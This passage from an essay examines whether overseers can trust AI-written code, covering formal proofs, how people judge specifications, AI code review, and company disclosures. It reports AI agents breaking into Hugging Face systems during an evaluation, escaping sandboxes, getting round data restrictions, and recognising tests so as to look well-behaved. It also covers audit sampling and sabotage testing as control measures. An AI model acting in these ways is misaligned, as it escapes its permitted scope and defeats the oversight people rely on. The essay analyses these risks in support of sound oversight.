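The paper's summary gives the higher figures, but a company that used only one model would have got the lower ones. The models tested date from 2025, and progress has been fast. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the model receives the code and has to complete the proof, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects with several modules each, rather than on single functions. With 90 minutes per project, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. An overseer needs the complete set of proofs, because a missing proof may mean that the agent ran out of time or that the code is wrong.

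The proofs are much longer than the code. GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of code per project and 1,077 lines of proof. People's proofs are no shorter. The best-known verified program of any size is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The table adds the time it would take to read each part at 400 lines an hour, the upper limit for careful code review:

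| Part of seL4 | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Program, in C | 8,700 | 22 hours |
| Specification | 4,900 | 12 hours |
| Proof | about 200,000 | 500 hours |

A machine checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. But an overseer who reads the specification instead of the program might save little time, because the specification is more than half as long as the program and mathematical statements usually take longer to read than code.

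She would save much more by asking for proofs of the few properties that matter most, such as that no user can open another user's files. Such a property may take only a few lines to state, even if the program has a million. She would still need tests or readers for everything the proofs don't cover.

Having to prove code correct can also make it simpler. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a plainer, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The loss of efficiency resembles the "legibility tax" that OpenAI measured when it trained a model to write solutions that were easier to check.

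### Whether programmers can judge a specification

Tests and proofs can replace reading only if people can tell a good specification from a bad one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a series of short functions, each with a description of what it should do and a postcondition written by a language model. They judged whether each postcondition was correct, which in this study meant that it never rejected a right answer.

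The participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Those who accepted an incorrect postcondition took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the error took 123. More experienced programmers did no better.

Some postconditions came with a comment explaining them in English. Overall, the comments did not help, even when accurate. Comments that left out part of what the postcondition required were worse than accurate ones, and they made participants more confident than they were with no comment.

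If a quarter of the postconditions an AI writes are incorrect, reviewers as accurate as these participants would reject 26% of the correct ones, and 19% of those they accepted would still be incorrect. Such a review would hardly be worth the time, since it would lower the share of incorrect postconditions only from 25% to 19%.

The function that misled people most takes two lists and returns the values they have in common, in order and without repeats. The participants saw one of these two postconditions, where l1 and l2 are the lists and ret is the result:

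```
correct:    all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
incorrect:  ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Of the people who saw the correct postcondition, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong. The incorrect postcondition fails when the first list repeats a value that is also in the second list. For example, if the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the postcondition compares that answer with 1, 1.

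Both postconditions also have the fault from the sorting example, since a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy either one. The first is "correct" only in that it accepts every right answer, and it also accepts many wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous for an overseer than rejecting right ones. A postcondition that rejects right answers tends to cause trouble as soon as someone runs a working program against it, but one that is too weak lets a faulty program through without warning.

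Kaufman and colleagues separately asked the programmers to rate how completely each postcondition described the function. Among the correct postconditions, those that would catch a larger share of deliberately introduced bugs tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was low (0.18, where 1 would be perfect). So the programmers had some sense of which postconditions were too weak, but not enough to rely on.

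The study's postconditions came from OpenAI models that are now several generations old, and the researchers left out the most obvious mistakes. Newer models probably write fewer incorrect postconditions, but the remaining errors may be no easier to see. The functions were short, and nothing suggests that people would do better with the thousands of lines that specify an operating system.

### When an AI writes the specification too

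If writing specifications is slow and people are bad at judging them, a company may be tempted to have the agent write them. The proof then shows only that the agent's code agrees with the agent's specification. For example, an agent might take "keep the room near 20 degrees" to mean that the heating should be on exactly when the room is colder than 20. It could then write the single-threshold thermostat, specify it in the same words, and prove it correct, even though the boiler would still switch on and off all day.

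Ma and colleagues tested how formal specifications affect Claude Opus 4.8's ability to resolve issues. The model resolved 85% of the issues without a specification and 95% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

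They also report that 51% of the specifications failed the audit where the model had resolved the issue, and 92% where it had not. These figures do not fit with the 56%, since the two groups combined could not have a failure rate below 51%, so they probably count different sets of specifications. On either count, a large share of the model's specifications were faulty, including many for issues it had resolved, so an overseer could not have inferred from working code that its specification was sound.

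People and machines working together make fewer mistakes, but they still make some. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions from their collection, whose specifications came from many sources, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were bad translations. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand, but agents then tried to prove that some were impossible to satisfy and were right about several. Such proofs can expose specifications that require too much or contradict themselves, but not those that require too little.

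Weak specifications need a different check. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors try to write a wrong program that nevertheless met the specification. They also took a correct program, changed one operator at a time, and checked that the proof then failed. An overseer could similarly ask several models for the worst program that satisfies the specification and look at what it does, rather than judge the formula by eye. Almost anyone can see that a sorting function should not return an empty list, even if they would have missed the gap in the formula that allowed it.

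Kaufman and colleagues have some evidence that people already think this way. In a follow-up, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They judged a postcondition incorrect in 29 cases, and in 18 of those they used an example on which it failed, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. The researchers did not test whether showing people such examples from the start would improve their judgement, though that experiment would be fairly easy to run. It would also help to know how often the models miss a real gap.

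### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists argued about unread proofs long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it, connect it with other results and use it, and that a proof on paper is not enough. They imagined a programmer who leaves a verifier running and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". Proofs about programs are so long and dull, they argued, that nobody would read and develop them the way mathematicians do with proofs of theorems.

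Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of program verification, called an earlier version of the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A calmer reply is that a theorem either follows from its axioms or it doesn't, however many people have read the proof. Modern proof checkers strengthen this reply. Lean checks every proof with a small core program that people can study closely and that has already checked a vast number of other proofs. For a proof of 20,000 lines, passing this check is much better evidence of correctness than a tired reader's approval.

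Another argument by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis has held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so at some point someone has to get from one to the other without a proof. Ma and colleagues accept the same limit when they write that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches what people meant by a request in ordinary language.

Mathematicians now face the problem on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. A referee who spent a week on each would need almost 14 years. With a Lean proof, the referee can skip the individual steps and check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. This is usually easier than checking a software specification, because a theorem often takes only a few lines to state and uses definitions that mathematicians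 have agreed on for decades.

Williamson, whose lecture notes cover the AI results of September 2026, worries less about errors than about losing understanding. He argues that mathematicians have for centuries used proof as a measure of understanding, because people rarely had one without the other. That began to change in the 1970s, when a computer checked thousands of cases to complete the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. A 2016 proof takes up 200 terabytes. Williamson expects AI to supply many more proofs without understanding, and thinks mathematicians will have to change what they reward.

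He quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. Understanding one theorem helps mathematicians find the next. An overseer deciding whether to allow a component for a particular use may need to know only that the right theorem about it is true. If she later has to repair the component, or decide whether it is safe for a use that the specification did not cover, she will also need to know why the theorem is true.

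### What a proof assumes about the world

A proof relates a program to a mathematical description of the world, and the description may be wrong. Brian Cantwell Smith made this objection in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). One of his examples was an American early-warning system that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 after its radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm if the people who wrote the specification had forgotten about the moon.

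James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can apply only to a program as an abstract object, because no theorem can guarantee how a physical machine will behave. The team behind seL4 stated that its 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine-level code worked correctly.

Proofs about everyday software need further assumptions. One issue that Ma and colleagues used came from a charting program that sometimes cut off part of the picture. Their proof shows that the corrected code finds a frame that encloses every point, but it assumes that an existing function called by the new code returns all the points when asked to. The proof is also about a Lean version of the code, while the real program is in Python. They tested the existing function on many inputs and compared the Lean and Python versions on at least 100,000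 more. Applying the proof to the real program therefore depends on these tests. If someone later changes the existing function, Lean will still accept the proof, but it may no longer be true of the program.

The same is true of the thermostat with a limit of 25 degrees. The proof is about what the sensor reads. If the sensor breaks and reads zero, the heating will keep running and the room may reach 30 degrees, even though the proof is still valid.

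This gives overseers a reason to ask what a proof assumes. It is not a reason to prefer reading, because someone who reads the code cannot see a broken sensor either. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, so in the chart program an overseer would find the assumption about the existing function. But the thermostat's proof contains nothing about the room, so the list would not include the assumption that the sensor works. A heating engineer would have to point out that assumption, and could then have the boiler switch off whenever the reading stays at zero.

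## Whether the AI that writes and reviews the code can be trusted

Most AI-written code comes without a proof, so companies rely mainly on review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed about 84% of pull requests by April 2026. An overseer who accepts code because it passed such a review trusts the whole process behind it. That trust normally rests on independent checks, a known history of failures, and experts who can judge the results. All of these are harder to get when AI writes the code, checks it, and explains it to the person who approves it.

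The general lesson of Thompson's 1984 lecture is that reading source code does not settle whether a program is safe if the tools that process the code are untrusted. Coding teams now have more of these tools, including models that review and summarise code. If a model's summary of a change leaves out the line that matters, an engineer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it. A compiler can change what a program does, but a model that only reviews or summarises code leaves it unchanged, so anyone can still check the summary against the file. This protects people only if somebody does it from time to time.

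### What AI reviewers comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of changed code, drawn from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what the code was for, requested tests and explained things to the author. When an AI started a review, the conversation ended after the AI's first comment 85% to 87% of the time.

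Asking questions is one of the main ways a reviewer finds out whether anyone understands a change. When reviewing the thermostat that adjusts its own thresholds, an AI might suggest a clearer name for the number 0.1, while a person might ask why it is 0.1 and learn that nobody knows.

Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those from AI. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code. The AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt weren't necessarily wrong. Developers can ignore a machine without offending anyone, and many of its suggestions may have been correct but too trivial to bother with. An overseer also can't use the adoption rate to learn about faults that both human and AI reviewers missed.

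Only 928 of the conversations concerned an AI's review of code that an AI had submitted, and in 94% of these the agent was reviewing its own work. Zhong and colleagues classified code by the account that opened the pull request, so code that an engineer generated with AI and submitted under her own name counted as human. Even so, they mostly measured AI comments on changes that people submitted, whereas companies such as OpenAI and StrongDM depend on AI to check code that AI wrote.

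More recently, Newman, Bird and colleagues studied how developers divide the work in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the 322 respondents who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees were comfortable trusting AI to deal with low-level problems. This division seems sensible, since people would do the higher-level reviewing that AI reviewers mostly leave out.

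Using AI for review did not obviously save developers time, though. Those who did so reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. The teams under most pressure may have been the first to turn to AI, which would hide some of the benefit. The response rate was also low, at 9% of the developers invited. Half of those asked said that code review had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed. If that half is right, the next generation of reviewers will have had less practice at the judgements that are supposed to be left to people.

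### How many faults they catch

Leaving the low-level faults to AI is safe only if the AI finds them. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The model rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published security vulnerabilities in a benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%.

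No human reviewer could look for that many vulnerabilities in a reasonable time. But Anthropic designed the benchmark and ran it on its own model, and some of the vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data. The benchmark also includes only vulnerabilities that someone had already found. A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged every line would detect every vulnerability.

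Security holes are also only one kind of fault. A search for them might well miss a mistake like the one that limited how many long filenames Bun could store, or a packing rule that wastes bins.

AI models are quickly getting better at finding bugs, as Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser shows. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 had still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, which was only ten weeks older. An overseer who had taken a clean report from the older model as a sign that few bugs were left would have been mistaken.

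### Whether they miss the same faults

A team can run several AI reviewers on each change, and Sumner did so for Bun. How much the second reviewer adds depends on whether it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults, about the rate for Mythos 5.2 on known vulnerabilities:

| Of the faults the first reviewer misses, the second also misses | Share of all faults that get past both |
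|---|---|
| 10% (their mistakes are unrelated) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (they have the same blind spots) | 10% |

The two reviewers have the same benchmark scores in every row, but the pair is ten times as reliable in the first row as in the last. The same reasoning applies to the agent that writes the code. The faults in a finished change are those the agent did not notice while writing it, and a reviewer with similar training could find fewer of them than its score on faults in other people's code would suggest.

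One measured clue comes from an unnamed security firm, which told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had escaped every other frontier model the firm tested. For those bugs, using all the other models together would have been no better than using any one of them. Each of the remaining bugs was found by at least one other model. We can't tell from this figure whether the other models shared a blind spot or the missed bugs were too hard for weaker models.

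To separate these, researchers could take models that find about the same number of known faults and count how often each pair misses the same ones. If two models from one company share more misses than two from different companies, a reviewer from the same company as the writing model is less useful than its score indicates. This comparison would need only a set of known faults and the results that companies already collect. The set should include some faults that agents introduced in real work, since the question is whether reviewers catch mistakes that models make.

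In the translation of Bun, the reviewers were copies of the model that had written the code. Sumner's precautions should have stopped them from accepting the writer's justifications, but could not remove any blind spot from their shared training. The 19 known faults that got through don't show whether a model from another company would have caught more.

Rival models can also be unreliable reviewers, because a model told to check for sabotage may mistake an ordinary error for it. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes an accusation that began when a company founder told a Google model to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. The accusation is unverified, and Anthropic rejects it.

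### Whether a model can tell what people will understand

Even an AI that catches nearly every fault may be a poor judge of whether people can follow the code. This matters to any company that cannot afford enough human readers and uses a model instead, for example to score the legibility of each program in a search for packing rules.

Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, tested how well models can fill this role. In an earlier study, 63 professional developers and students had read Java code and answered multiple-choice questions about it, producing 444 evaluations. Rong and colleagues gave language models the same questions and checked whether the models answered correctly about the same code that people had understood.

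The models matched professional developers most closely and students much less closely. Telling a model to answer as a student did not reliably improve the match and sometimes made it worse. So a model might be a reasonable stand-in for an experienced engineer, but a company should not assume that code is clear to a newcomer because a model has answered in the role of one. The same doubt applies to auditors and regulators who do not write software for a living.

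Writing questions for every new program is slow, so Rong and colleagues also tried an automatic measure. A model summarises the purpose of a program several times, and software scores how similar each pair of summaries is. For k summaries, the measure is the average over all pairs:

```
consistency = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ (k × (k − 1) ÷ 2)
```

Three summaries make three pairs. If the pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, the consistency is 0.94, and the program counts as one that the model understands. But the summaries can agree and all be wrong. For example, all three might describe the self-adjusting thermostat as responding to the weather outside, although nothing in the code measures it.

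Rong and colleagues therefore had a stronger model either compare the summaries with its own or judge them directly. This solved much of the problem, but an overseer then has to trust the stronger model.

Test questions are better evidence than anyone's impression of whether a person or model understands code. In 19.3% of cases, undergraduates in the earlier study claimed to understand a piece of code and then answered at most one question about it correctly.

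The code in this comparison came from open-source projects and predates coding agents, so it cannot show whether a model would flag a rule such as c14 as hard for people. A model that can work out c14's scores instantly might not flag it.

### Researchers who no longer read the code

Some people who build these systems already see their work mostly through other models. Daniel Selsam, an early developer of the proof checker Lean who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, warned in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are becoming less able and less willing to "take true ownership" of model-driven research. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and that he barely looks at raw code any more.

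Bodkin and colleagues also quote another OpenAI researcher, known by the pseudonym roon, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first wrote. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and she realises she has lost track of what she has been doing. Anthropic now says Claude writes 90% of its code, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026).

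Three remarks do not show how common this is, and Selsam was arguing for a conclusion. But he helped build a tool for checking programs and proofs, so he is unlikely to have stopped reading code because he saw no point in it. His account also fits the rise in unreviewed changes measured by He et al.

The habit may be hard to reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise automated systems gradually lose the skills supervision requires because they stop practising them. It draws on automation research since the 1980s and on recent work in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. It is a position paper, not an experiment on coding teams.

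Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If tired overseers approve weak work, a model trained on their approval may learn to produce more of it, much as in Wen's experiment with hurried evaluators.

### What the companies report about their own models

AI companies now publish a lot about how their models misbehave, and this evidence gives mixed support for trusting the models. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. This is a problem for overseers, because a company that relies on automated checks needs its agents not to interfere with those checks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1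 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal and considers them much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

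Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's official rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", because those earlier incidents had made the company less certain. The rating stayed at "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and it is also "low" for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating, but complains that once the data have been collected, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold based on "vibes".

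One set of tests shows a large improvement. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach, after deliberately weakening it. There were more than 1,800 scenarios, and most had no solution without an escape. Help Net Security gives the share in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
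| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement may be real, but a model could also get a low number in the last row because it has learned to recognise tests rather than to respect limits. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

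Comparing the scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't would help tell them apart, though a model can be suspicious without mentioning it. Anthropic also relies on other evidence, including reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research on the models' internal workings.

Outsiders have had limited means to check these judgements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's argument using only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

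### What record would justify trust without understanding

Supporters of trusting the producer can answer much of this well by pointing out that programmers already trust compilers because of their track record. If a coding agent and its reviewers had a long enough record on the same kind of work, an overseer could accept their code for the same reason, even if she doubted her own ability to read it.

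Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this kind when it claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The company doesn't rest its case on this claim alone, and it lists among the limitations that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The rarer the failures have to be, the longer the record must be. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 merged changes contain a serious fault. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability that a random sample of n changes contained no serious faults would be 0.999 to the power n. This falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995, so auditors would have to examine that many changes and find no serious faults. The last column assumes 2,000 working hours a year and one hour per change, the time it takes to read 200 lines carefully.

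| Failure rate to rule out | Changes to audit without finding a serious fault | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 years |

If the auditors find one serious fault, the figure in the second row rises to about 4,740 changes. If they recognise only half the serious faults they look at, the figure doubles. A large company could audit that many changes.

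Ordinary use adds evidence without extra work, but mostly about faults that users notice, so the record also has to include audits of changes that appear to work.

A company also has to test the reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues (2026) that would help. In the first, the company instructs an AI to sabotage the company's research and sees whether the usual checks catch the sabotage. In the second, the company records how serious each discovered defect was, how long it went unnoticed, and which people or systems had reviewed the change that introduced it. The company should keep separate records for each type of task.

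Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after about ten weeks. Eight people auditing full-time could have finished the sample for 1 in 1,000 just as the new model arrived. Part of the record would carry over if the new model did at least as well on the same planted faults, but the sandbox results show that behaviour can change a lot from one version to the next, though in that case it improved.

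Slower releases would give records time to build up. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and its alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Chief executive Dario Amodei called this a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

Someone outside the company must also be able to check the record. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September, thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and he applies this to OpenAI as much as to its competitors (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). A defect count that a company keeps private, or that its own model compiled, would not meet his standard.

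Selsam's objection is the hardest to answer. He argues that models can increasingly detect when people are watching, that they will look well-behaved in every test, and that current models may already be the most capable ones whose test results can be trusted. If he is right, overseers would learn almost nothing more about how a model would act unsupervised by watching it behave well under supervision for longer.

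Auditors can partly avoid the problem of models recognising artificial tests by sampling real work after it has been merged. The model cannot predict which changes they will pick. This works against carelessness, and against a model that cuts corners whenever it expects not to be caught. But a model that does honest work for as long as people could stop it would pass, since every change in the sample would be sound.

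Selsam's fear is about extreme cases, and his evidence comes mainly from agents that broke out of evaluations, not from faults in delivered code. For a packing rule, the worst outcome is some wasted bins, so an overseer mostly needs to know how often the producer makes mistakes, which she can learn from a measured record. For a component that decides what other AI systems are allowed to do, one dishonest change could cause serious harm, so she would have good reason to insist on a short program that people have read and whose limits someone has proved.
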